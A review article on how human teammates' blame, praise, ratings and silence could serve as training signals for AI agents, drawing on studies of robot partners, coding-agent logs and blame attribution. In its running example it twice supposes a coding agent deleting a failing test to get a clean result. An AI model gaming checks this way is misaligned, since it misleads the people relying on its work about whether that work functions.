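# Blame and Reward from Human Teammates as Training Signals for AI Agents

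## What are blame and reward signals in a human–AI team?

Blame and reward signals are people's reactions to what an AI system does while working with them, such as thanks, complaints, corrections, or a press of a thumbs-down button. Developers can train the system on these reactions so that it does more of what people reward and less of what they blame it for. The idea is older than today's chatbots. Clicker training for animals inspired TAMER, an early framework for teaching software through human feedback. These signals now arise in ordinary work, for example when a programmer tells a coding assistant that it has broken something.

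### The team and its terms

A human–AI team consists of at least one person and one AI agent whose actions jointly determine a shared outcome. Researchers agree on little beyond that. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers whose "teams" ranged from a person and a face-recognition system controlling entry to a building to two people and an AI system on an aerial reconnaissance mission. The most common human role, found in 18 studies, was to accept or reject the system's recommendation and make the final decision. Teammates may not share responsibility equally, because an AI system, unlike a human teammate, cannot be entirely responsible for a decision (*Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, 2025). *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that people still expect of an AI system what they expect of colleagues, even where those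 expectations fit badly.

The remaining terms are easiest to follow through one example. A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to get a new version of an app ready for release. The agent updates a software library, runs the tests and publishes the new version. An hour later the app is crashing on customers' phones, and the developer types, "You broke the release."

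An agent is an AI system that chooses actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent more concretely as an AI system with tools for acting, such as running code or sending messages. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions in each situation, e.g. "when the tests pass, publish". The developer's message is evaluative feedback because the developer told the agent how bad its behaviour was but not what to do instead. "Ask me before you publish" would have been an instruction.

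Approval is any sign that the developer is satisfied, such as a thumbs-up or an accepted edit. Her need is what would serve her purpose, and she can approve work that doesn't meet it. If the agent had deleted a failing test, she might have thanked it for a clean test run, even though she needed a working app.

Credit assignment means working out which action, and whose, caused an outcome or led to feedback. The agent may have taken forty steps before the crash, some with the developer's permission. A reward model is a learned function that predicts how a person would evaluate behaviour. After training on thousands of earlier reactions, it might give a low score to publishing without permission, and the agent can then train on these scores without a person judging each attempt.

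### Blame in thought and blame in speech

Blame can be a private judgement that someone is at fault, or the act of expressing that judgement. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) describes it as both cognitive and social. What a person expresses can differ from what she judges. The developer may hold the agent at fault but repair the app by hand and type nothing, so the agent receives no signal. Or she may write "You broke the release" where her manager will read it, knowing that she approved the library update herself, so the agent receives a signal that does not match her judgement.

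Blame also does not require a moral offence. Portmore points out in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame* that people blame themselves for non-moral failings too, such as poor athletic performance. In that sense, a developer can blame a coding agent for clumsy work whether or not she regards it as a moral being.

*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how blaming another person aloud can harm the critic, the accused and the community, and how communities limit this harm by expecting critics to back their accusations with evidence. It is unclear how far people show the same restraint when they blame software. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* holds that AI agents impose less social and emotional burden than human teammates do, so people may well blame an agent more freely than a colleague, and with less evidence.

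### What a single reprimand can mean

A developer might tell an agent "You broke the release" in at least four situations. The agent may have taken a bad action, such as running the tests against the wrong version of the library. It may have acted sensibly but had a bad outcome because the phone maker changed its own software that afternoon. It may have misunderstood what she wanted, taking "ready for release" to mean "released" when she wanted a draft to review. Or she may have been tired enough to snap at any small problem. The agent should change how it tests after a bad action, and its understanding of what she wants after a misunderstanding. If the cause was bad luck or her mood, it may not need to change anything.

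Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a notation that locates the difficulty. Call the raw reaction *m*, here the typed sentence. Before an agent can learn from it, a translation function φ has to turn it into a pair:

φ(*m*) = (*T*, *r*)

*T* is the target, the piece of behaviour the feedback is about, and *r* is a number for how good or bad that behaviour was. A program that only detects the tone of a sentence would return *r* = −1 in all four situations. The situations differ in *T*, which the sentence does not contain. Metz and colleagues therefore argue that φ should also take the context as input, which can include what the person knows and how exhausted they are.

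Briggs reaches a similar conclusion with the roles reversed in *Blame, What is it Good For?* A delivery robot hands a parcel to an office worker named Bob, and the parcel never arrives. Bob may have stolen it, forgotten it, found the destination locked, left it with someone of a similar name, or delivered it correctly before a third person took it. How the robot should deal with Bob in future depends on which explanation is true. If the destination was locked, for example, the robot should only stop giving him parcels for restricted areas. The computational models of blame that Briggs surveys produce only a degree of blame, which is not enough information for the robot to plan with.

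Agents often misread what a person wants. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to label 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against coding agents. Misread intent appeared in 27% of them and faulty code in 18%, and an episode could have more than one label. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that feedback can also concern a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and warn against treating these kinds of feedback as interchangeable.

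### The forms of feedback

Ratings given through buttons, sliders or points need the least conversion into a training signal, because the person has already supplied a number. These ratings have their own bias, however. If rating is optional, Metz and colleagues expect people to do it mainly when they are very pleased or very displeased.

Praise and reprimand in words carry more information, and tone of voice, facial expressions and head gestures add to it. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) treats all of these as evaluative signals. People teaching in words also do more than evaluate. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people each played ten games in which one person taught the other by message. Teachers gave evaluations in 63% of games, described desirable features in 34%, and told the learner outright what to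 do in only 6%. The researchers attributed the low rate of direct instruction to the task, in which the best route was hard to spell out.

In a correction, the user states or implies what the agent should have done. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a YES or NO answer, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains that they had said YES or NO only. The complaint identifies the fault almost exactly. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions with coding agents and distinguished corrections from rejections of the work and from reports that it failed. When a user reports only that the work failed, the agent has to work out far more than it would from a correction.

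People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than disapproval. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. In another 7%, the person had received enough help to carry on alone. An agent that counted every interruption as a punishment would learn to avoid giving that help. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues that the choice to interrupt is still informative, because someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it, which suggests that stopping it was the better remedy.

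People also react to an agent's work through what they do with it. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into the version the developer saved. The share rose to 65.0% where the agent had written practically all of the saved code. The rise could reflect better work or less checking, and Baumann and colleagues leave both explanations open.

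Silence is the hardest form to interpret, and learning systems treat it differently. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a language model judge users' replies and tells it to count simply moving on to the next stage as positive feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) treats silence, settling for a result, and leaving without a word as unclear, and has the agent learn nothing from them.

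Evidence from chatbots suggests caution in treating a user's silence as approval. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these users asked one question and left, so they had little chance to complain, but even in longer conversations half of the failures drew no overt sign. Newer models fail less often, so silence is now more likely to follow a good result, but it is still a poor substitute for approval when nobody knows whether the user checked the result.

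### Teammates and hired raters

Much of the training that language models receive from human feedback relies on raters rather than teammates. Usually, a rater sees two finished answers to the same prompt and says which is better, and a reward model learns from many such choices. The designer of the comparison decides in advance what the rater will judge, and the rater has to look at it and give an answer. A teammate chooses when to speak and about what, so neither the behaviour that receives feedback nor the behaviour that doesn't is a random sample of what the agent does.

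The teammate also lives with the outcome, which is the main attraction of such feedback. The developer knows what the app is for and finds out whether it runs. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty answers from 1,000 cases of negative feedback in real conversations, both with and without the user's feedback. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it; for the smaller model the figures were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with feedback succeeded, an AI judge comparing the two revisions chose it in just 34% to 54% of cases. The measure of success favours a model that has read the user's complaint, because it tests whether the revision addressed that complaint, and it agreed only weakly with human checks on these real conversations. Even so,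 users evidently supply information that is hard to recover from the answers alone.

Some of that information concerns only the person who gave it. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan has told the agent about their own diet. The same researchers used a model to classify the feedback, and it labeled 47.9% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

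A human teammate may have caused part of the failure they are judging, whereas a rater comparing two answers contributed to neither. In 44% of the misread-intent episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the developer's request had left a consequential gap, which the agent filled with a plausible guess. A developer who reprimands the agent in such a case may sincerely blame it for the whole failure, even though the request was partly at fault.

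Teammates also judge work they have only partly seen. The logs in *SWE-chat* contain about 2 million tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or running a command) and 229,000 user prompts, or roughly nine actions per prompt. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without manually approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%.

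Finally, the teammate reacts in the middle of a task. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, explain that nobody can test a new coding agent by resending the messages from an old session, because each message responds to what the earlier agent had just done. A complaint about a premature change makes no sense if the new agent waited. Stopping people to ask for an explicit rating would remove some of the ambiguity, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that such requests can be disruptive.

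### From a failure to the right lesson

An agent learns the right lesson from feedback only if four steps succeed in order. The person must notice how the agent has done, attribute the result to the right action and the right party, and express that judgement, and the agent must then interpret the expression correctly. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the agent would learn the right lesson from only about 66% of its failures.

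Whether a person notices a failure depends on what they can observe. Kongsilp used a separate model to read simulated users' reactions and mark which of the day's attempts had succeeded, then trained a small language model on those attempts each night. In one experiment, the users were customers who could not see whether the agent had carried out their request. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts the agent was trained on were failures for which customers had thanked it. Better interpretation could not have helped, because the customers did not know that anything was wrong.

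People can blame the wrong action even when the failure itself is obvious. The developer sees that the app began to crash just after the agent published it, so she blames the publishing, but the crashes were caused by the library update she approved that morning. An agent that accepts her explanation will become more hesitant to publish and will keep updating libraries as before.

People differ in how readily they express blame and reward. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) grouped chatbot users by their skill with AI and found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent, who push back and refine more. An agent trained on complaints would therefore get disproportionately more feedback from skilled users, and might learn little about the failures that less skilled users put up with.

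An agent can mistake politeness for praise. When a user warmly thanked the assistant for trying and said they would look on their own, an early version of Kongsilp's reading model scored the message as full praise, with confidence above 0.9. Mirsky and colleagues raise the problem that an agent may also lack a way to represent the feedback it receives. If it can record only whether publishing was good or bad, it cannot record that the developer wanted it to ask her first.

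## Do people praise and punish an AI teammate according to its performance?

People react to how well an AI teammate performs, but also to what it looks like, how much it says and how much of the work it leaves to them. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games, where the experimenter knows how well each partner played and can compare this with the praise, points or ratings people gave. Almost all of these studies measure the feedback but don't train an agent on it.

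### What would make feedback reliable?

A developer who works with two coding agents gives feedback with the right sign if she praises good work and criticises bad work. Her feedback is sensitive to quality if she criticises a crashed release more than a clumsy variable name. It is consistent if she reacts to the same mistake the same way on Monday and Friday, and if a colleague with the same aims would react as she does. She treats equal partners equally if she gives the same feedback to two agents that do the same work, whatever their names or manners.

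Feedback can pass one of these tests and fail another. A developer who thanks both agents for everything is consistent, but neither agent can learn from her which work was good. If another developer is always a little kinder to one agent, each agent can still learn which of its own attempts she preferred, but a manager who used her feedback to choose between them might pick the worse agent.

### Plus and minus points for a robot dog

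*The carrot and the stick* (Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter, 2008) is the most direct test with robots. The researchers told participants that they were entering a tournament for teams of two. Each player named or counted objects in pictures, and both players' correct answers contributed equally to the team score. After each picture, the screen showed whether the partner had answered correctly. The participant could then give the partner any number of plus points, including none, for a correct answer, or minus points for a wrong one. These points went into a separate individual score, and the researchers left open whether they would affect how the partner played. Every partner played two rounds of 20 pictures, one with 20% errors and one with 40%.

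In the first study, twelve students each played with a human, a computer and three robots shown only in photographs: Tron-X, a humanoid with visible machinery; PKD, an android with a lifelike face; and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Neither the type of partner nor the error rate had a significant overall effect on how often people gave points or how many they gave. Comparisons of individual pairs suggested that participants punished AIBO less often than the human or the computer when it made few errors, and some said they found it "very cute" and did not want to punish it. This evidence is weak because the p-values for the two comparisons were 0.020 and 0.039, and a correction for all ten pairs of partners would require a value below 0.005.

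The second study had 25 participants, who each played with a human and with AIBO. Twelve of them sat back to back with their partner in the same room, where they could hear AIBO moving. The other 13 played with a partner who was elsewhere. Participants praised AIBO more often than the human partner (p = 0.014) and were more satisfied with its performance, although both partners had the same error rate. They punished the two about equally. Neither the error rate nor the partner's presence changed how often people used their opportunities to praise or punish.

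Participants also misjudged how often they had praised their partners, underestimating it for a partner that made few errors and overestimating it for one that made many. Compared with how often they had actually given praise, their estimates were lower for AIBO than for the human. They were therefore unaware of favouring the robot, and a questionnaire at the end of the session would not have revealed it.

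### What the points can and cannot show

Participants in the game could give plus points only after a correct answer and minus points only after a wrong one, so they could not praise a mistake or punish a success. The screen also identified errors and who made them, which is often the hardest part of judging a real teammate. Participants decided only whether to express a judgement and how strongly. Answers were either right or wrong, so the experiment could not show whether people punish a serious error more than a trivial one.

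It is tempting to read the missing effect of error rate as proof that people ignore performance. Bartneck and colleagues themselves contrast their first result with an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, in which people punished teammates more the less they contributed. But they measured praise as a share of correct answers and punishment as a share of wrong ones. Suppose that each reaction is worth one point, and call the partner's error rate *e*, the share of correct answers that earn praise *p*, and the share of wrong answers that earn punishment *m*. Over 20 pictures, the partner's net score is

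*N* = 20 × [(1 − *e*) × *p* − *e* × *m*]

If *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.4 (invented figures), a partner with 20% errors gets 16 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.4 = 6.4 points, and one with 40% errors gets 12 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.4 = 2.8. The better partner earns more than twice as much, even though the participant's habits are the same in both rounds. Someone who judged every answer on its merits would produce the same pattern that the researchers found, and that pattern is desirable for an agent that has to learn which of its actions were good.

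The extra praise for AIBO departs more clearly from reliability, but it would have to be large to mislead anyone about which partner was better. With the same invented figures, an AIBO that made 40% errors would match a human who made 20% only if participants praised 80% of AIBO's correct answers and 50% of the human's. The extra praise may also have been fair. The researchers had told all the participants that the task was easy for people and much harder for robots, so they may have been giving AIBO credit for a more difficult achievement.

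Another problem is that few participants believed they were playing with a real robot. Only one of the 12 in the first study and five of the 25 in the second said afterwards that they had believed it. Bartneck and colleagues point out that asking people whether they "really believed" something invites doubt, so some may have believed it while they played. Still, a person who suspects that the partner is a computer program with a picture attached has little reason to take its feedback seriously.

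The literature also looks larger than it is, because two earlier papers report the same studies and are not independent replications. *Use of Praise and Punishment in Human-Robot Collaborative Teams* (Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter, 2006) reported the 12-person study, and *Well done, Robot!* (Reichenbach, Bartneck and Carpenter, 2006) reported the 25-person study, with identical statistics.

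Bartneck and colleagues advise that robots which adapt to their users should pay more attention to praise than to punishment, because praise seemed to depend more on how the robot's performance compared with people's expectations. This advice is better suited to a designer who wants to know whether a robot exceeded expectations than to one who wants to know how well it performed. Two partners with the same error rate received different amounts of praise but similar amounts of punishment, which makes praise the more biased measure of performance. Punishment is not a safe alternative, however, because participants had only four or eight chances per round to punish a partner, against 16 or 12 to praise it, and a real difference in punishment would have been harder to detect.

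### Fairness and appearance

Teammates judge a partner's conduct as well as its accuracy. In *The Influence of Robots' Fairness on Humans' Reward-Punishment Behaviors and Trust*, Cao and Chen (2024) distinguish fair robots, selfish robots, and robots that give up their own advantage for the team. They note that few studies had looked at how such behaviour affects teamwork.

Experiments with economic games suggest that people do respond to an AI teammate's performance. Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers*, found that participants cooperated when a robot cooperated and acted selfishly when it was selfish. Participants also preferred a mute, non-interactive robot when the payoff was high and a more human-like one when it was low.

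People do not always respond better to more generous behaviour. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people played ten rounds, each with a new partner they knew to be either a human or a machine, and exchanged messages before each choice. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but less with selfish agents and with agents that almost always cooperated. Cooperation is an ambiguous sign of approval in such games, though, since a player may like a generous partner and still take advantage of it.

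Unequal treatment can also work against machines. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023) found that bots gained less trust than people did by helping others and punishing those who did not help. AIBO received extra credit for the same work and these bots received less, so a designer cannot correct for this bias with a fixed adjustment.

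A robot's appearance also affects the kind of feedback people give it. In Austermann, Yamada and colleagues (2010), *Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid*, ten people taught household tasks to a humanoid robot and six taught them to a dog-shaped one. Both robots had the same synthesised voice, similar gestures and the same simulated rate of learning. Personal remarks such as "thank you" made up 53% of the feedback to the humanoid and 25% of the feedback to the dog. Comments on performance, such as "well done", made up 38% for the humanoid and 70% for the dog. Both differences were statistically significant, despite the small groups. Five of the six people with the dog used touch as a reward, compared with one of the ten with the humanoid. A program that learned to recognise praise from the dog's users would therefore miss much of what the humanoid's users meant as praise.

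People need to be able to judge a move before they can react to it properly. In *"Good robot", "bad robot"* (Austermann and Yamada, 2008), people taught simple games to an AIBO, using speech, gesture and touch as they pleased. *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, a later chapter by the same researchers, reports that 78% of the feedback was speech, 21% was touch and less than 1% was gesture. In the chapter's own experiment, with ten participants, the robot deliberately made good and bad moves, and its software labelled whatever the person did next as approval after a good move and disapproval after a bad one. Once trained on one person's reactions, the software could tell that person's approval from disapproval 96% of the time.

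This method assumes that people reward good actions and punish bad ones. That is reasonable in a picture-matching game, where it is easy to see whether two pictures match. It is less reasonable in Connect Four, where a good move may not help until several turns later, and participants were unsure what to reward. On a scale where 1 was the best score, they rated the robot's understanding of their feedback 2.9, compared with 1.3 in the picture-matching game. Much of a coding agent's work is more like Connect Four than picture matching.

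### When people prefer the weaker player

More recent experiments are larger and use more capable partners, though most collect ratings or choices rather than praise and blame. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied 241 people playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and can communicate only through a few permitted hints. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, then rated both as teammates. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them good reason to care how the team did.

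Even so, the team's score only weakly predicted the ratings. The correlation was 0.35, which means that score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without a bot that played at random, the correlation fell to 0.20, or about 4% of the variation. Some of this weakness is to be expected, because the score also depends on the cards and the participant's own play, which someone judging only the bot's contribution would be right to discount. But the bots' average scores when playing with copies of themselves, which do not depend on the participant, predicted ratings no better once the random bot was left out (0.17). The variety of a bot's actions predicted ratings somewhat better (0.30).

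Siu and colleagues also gave participants a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", the closest thing in these studies to blame for a single action. Participants knew that pressing it would not change the bot's behaviour. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the available information showed that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the presses that followed a discard, it showed that the discarded card was playable. Most bots rarely made such blunders in games without humans, which suggests that people are good at spotting them. The other presses may have marked subtler mistakes, or sound moves that the participant did not understand. Siu and colleagues warn that a strong move can look like a blunder to someone who sees only a few turns ahead, in which case blame would penalise a good move.

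Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a sharper split between performance and preference. In their game, 287 people each worked with an AI partner to intercept moving targets worth different numbers of points. The baseline agent planned its own best route regardless of what the human was chasing. The other four agents avoided any target the human had selected, kept to the other half of the field, waited before moving, or went for the low-value targets. Each participant played with two of the five agents and said which they preferred.

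The baseline agent scored the most points, and when targets were scarce, its teams also had the highest combined score. But participants chose it in only 20% of comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. Neither the human's score nor the agent's notably affected which agent people chose. They tended to prefer agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already pursuing.

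However, people sometimes prefer the AI partner that performs better. In the first experiment of McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), *Controllable Complementarity*, 59 people compared two AI partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. One partner had learned only by playing with itself, and the other had experienced a wider range of behaviour in training. The second partner's teams delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in those four but not in the fifth.

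These results may differ partly because the gap in ability between partners was larger in some studies than in others. A partner that obstructs the kitchen or plays cards at random is hard to like, and in Hanabi the correlation between score and rating rose when the random bot was included. When every partner is competent, people can give more weight to other qualities. If so, feedback would be more useful for weeding out bad agents than for ranking good ones, but no study here has tested this by deliberately varying the gap in ability.

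### Five weeks with the same teammate

Most of these experiments last less than an hour and a half, so they reveal little about consistency over time. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 university students in 17 teams who worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy over five weeks. The teammate, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided when to join the chat. In nine teams it questioned quick agreement and raised neglected points of view. In the other eight it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but was instructed not to propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

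Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session analysed. Their trust in AI before the course predicted neither their initial ratings nor how those ratings changed. Within each team, ratings rose in sessions where the agent said more and fell where it said less (p = 0.0005). This is encouraging because feedback that follows the agent's recent behaviour can teach it something that feedback based on old attitudes cannot. But the amount an agent says is a poor measure of how much it helps. The agent may have said more when it had more to offer, or students may have mistaken talking for helping. The study did not independently measure the quality of the agent's contributions, so its data can't distinguish these explanations.

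Students also rated how well their team combined ideas, built on each other's suggestions and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent started below the others on this measure and finished above them, while some of their members were calling the agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". The agent may have slowly improved how these teams worked. Or putting up with an unhelpful teammate may have brought the students together, which would fit the finding that the teams that rated the agent least helpful improved the most. With only 17 teams, Nixon and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart. If the agent did improve the teamwork, training it on the helpfulness ratings would have taught it to stop doing something useful.

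### Is liking a partner a mistake?

Whether it is a mistake to prefer a lower-scoring partner depends on what the person needs. Mayer and colleagues told participants to aim for the highest team score but paid everyone the same five dollars. Someone who took part for an enjoyable half-hour lost nothing by choosing an agent that left them something to do, and their preference accurately reflected a need that the score did not measure. If the players had been rescue workers and the targets casualties, the same preference could have led to deaths.

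Designers may also be able to satisfy this preference with little loss in team performance. When targets were scarce, teams with the agent that left the human's selected targets alone scored close to teams with the baseline agent, and people chose it in 65% of comparisons instead of 20%. A designer who looked only at scores would have seen little reason to build it.

Other preferences rest on a misjudgement. In McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment, 116 people played with partners whose behaviour they could set, partners with fixed settings, and partners whose settings were hidden. When scores were equal, they rated the partner they could control as more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings, which is a matter of taste. But they also rated it as more effective, by about as much as if the team had delivered 1.2 extra dishes. An agent that treated this second rating as a measure of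 effectiveness would be misled, though it could correctly infer from it that people want control. Asking separately about enjoyment, control and results would help, although the answers can still influence one another.

One way to tell a need from a mistake is to see whether people keep a preference when it costs them money. McDonald and Gonzalez paid a bonus for each dish, and participants still mostly chose the controllable partner for their final round. In three of the five kitchens, they also favoured settings that told it to do one job and avoid another, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability. But participants had played only three rounds with each kind of partner before choosing, and may not have known which settings earned the most. Telling them beforehand how many dishes they could expect to lose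 with each choice would show whether they were willing to give up some of their bonus for a predictable partner or had misjudged which settings worked best.

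## Whom do people blame when a human–AI team fails?

In the game with the robot dog, a screen showed who made the error. When an app crashes or a bank makes bad loans, there is usually no such screen, and the person has to decide how much of the failure to blame on the AI system. Experiments have produced conflicting results about whom people blame. Some suggest that people shift blame to the machine to protect themselves. A recent series found that people hold the human more responsible when the partner is an AI system, even when they are that human. All of these studies measure how people judge a failure, but they don't train an agent on those judgements.

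### How people arrive at blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the end of a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. For example, the developer whose app crashed after a coding agent published it first notices that something has violated a norm, since an app should not crash on customers' phones. She then asks whether anyone caused the crash. If nobody did, she may be angry or worried, but she has nobody to blame. If the agent caused it, she asks whether it did so intentionally.

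If she decides that the agent acted intentionally, she considers its reasons. For example, she will blame it very little for deleting a failing test if the test checked a feature that no longer exists, but a great deal if it deleted the test just to produce a clean result. If she decides that the crash was unintentional, she asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. An agent whose job included testing on real phones had the obligation, but it lacked the capacity if it had no access to a phone.

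Someone who followed these steps faithfully would be a good teacher. Malle and colleagues point out that people who blame preventable accidents and excuse unpreventable ones focus on the behaviour most under the agent's control, which is also the behaviour that training can change. People expect critics to be able to back up their accusations, so asking the developer for her reasons would give the agent much of the information that "You broke the release" leaves out. But people can be angry without knowing why, which is one more reason not to rely on tone alone.

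Spellman replies in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people may not work through the questions in order, and that blame may be a repeated, two-way process that depends on imagining how events could have gone differently. On this view, a developer who already distrusts the agent might conclude that its publishing caused the crash, partly because she is inclined to blame it.

Luck also affects blame. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which people assigned harsher blame for the same reckless act when it caused severe harm than when it caused minor harm. One reason is that observers infer more carelessness from a worse result, but they also choose harsher penalties for worse results even when researchers control for perceived carelessness.

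This is hard on the unlucky person, but less of a problem for an agent that learns from many attempts. If an agent publishes a thousand times without testing and users scale their reprimands to the damage, the average reprimand will reflect the average damage. After only ten attempts, the reprimands may mostly reflect luck.

### Blaming the machine

Self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame others or circumstances for failure. *Are Computers Scapegoats* (Moon and Nass, 1998) tested how this bias applies when people work with computers, in an experiment with 80 people. It varied whether the computer's "personality" resembled the user's, whether the outcome was good or bad, and how much control the user had. After a bad outcome, people working with a dissimilar computer blamed it more, and themselves less, than people working with a similar one. After a good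 outcome, they gave it less credit and took more themselves. People with more control attributed more of the outcome to themselves, good or bad.

The experiment therefore shows that scapegoating varies with how a computer comes across to its user. When an agent learns from blame, this adds error unrelated to the agent's work. Two users could watch it make the same mistake and blame it to different degrees because one found its manner more familiar.

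People's beliefs about a teammate also affect how they assign blame. In *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games* (2011), 16 people played a team game with real or supposed human and AI teammates. Players assigned credit and blame differently depending on whether they thought a teammate was a human or a computer, and they misjudged the teammate's skill. Because the study was small and qualitative, it can't establish how large this effect is.

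Players may not be aware of this unequal treatment. Merritt and McGee (2012), in *Protecting artificial team-mates*, had 32 people play one session with a teammate they presumed to be human and another with an AI teammate. Players could protect a teammate by yelling at an enemy to draw its fire. The players' beliefs about how they had treated humans and agents did not match their behaviour, so surveys may measure blame as poorly as they measured praise for AIBO.

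People blame a machine openly when it costs them money. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot, Robovie, miscounted while scoring a scavenger hunt and denied participants a $20 prize they had earned. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said the robot was at least partly to blame. The participants had done nothing wrong, however, so they were not blaming the robot to cover for their own mistakes.

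People tend to blame a machine more when it acts more autonomously. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) describes an experiment, based on observations of a hospital delivery robot, that varied a robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and other participants less of both. The robot's explanations reduced the blame people put on other participants, but not the blame they put on the robot.

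Furlough, Stokes and Gillan found a similar pattern in a study that the World Economic Forum described in *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019). They showed 164 people several workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. People usually blamed the human when told that the human was operating the robot. When told that the robot was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, people usually blamed the robot, according to NC State University, where Gillan works.

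People can also be even-handed. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which 628 people judged written cases from driving, medicine and the military, with a human and a machine both acting autonomously. Participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and it made no difference whether that party was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one party more led them to blame the other less. This result is encouraging for training agents on blame, but the cases made it possible to tell who had behaved badly, which the developer with the crashing app would first have to find out.

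### Taking the blame for the machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team consisted of either two people or a person and an AI system. Participants then read that an investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but they did not learn which member had made it.

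Participants divided the responsibility with a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for one human in the team. In some conditions this human was another employee, and in others participants imagined themselves in that role. The averages were as follows.

| Experiment and mistake | Human being judged | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
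|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Other employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Other employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans customers could not repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discrimination | Other employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: discrimination | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human received 7 to 13 more points when the partner was an AI system. (The paper's overview lists the largest gap as 14, but the averages in its text differ by 13.) The gap was statistically significant in every comparison, although only narrowly in the first experiment (p = 0.036).

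Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI system as less free to choose what it does, and so look to the human for an explanation. In the second experiment, participants also rated how autonomous each team member was. Perceived autonomy accounted for less than half of the average effect (5.3 of 12.2 points). Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI system did not significantly increase the threat participants felt to their self-worth. They attributed less of a mind to it than to a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

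The evidence that autonomy affects blame is weaker than these figures suggest, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just held the human responsible might have rated the human as more autonomous to be consistent. Kim and Hinds varied autonomy themselves, so their experiment is better evidence, although it used a robot and a different task.

With the slider, every point of blame given to the human is also taken from the AI system, so the results can't show whether people thought worse of the human or better of the AI system. The slider also can't register an increase in blame for both. The human's share was about the same for falsified records as for wrong file numbers, which seems to conflict with the research on severe harm that Kupfer et al. review. But participants could have blamed both team members more for falsifying records and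 still divided the blame the same way.

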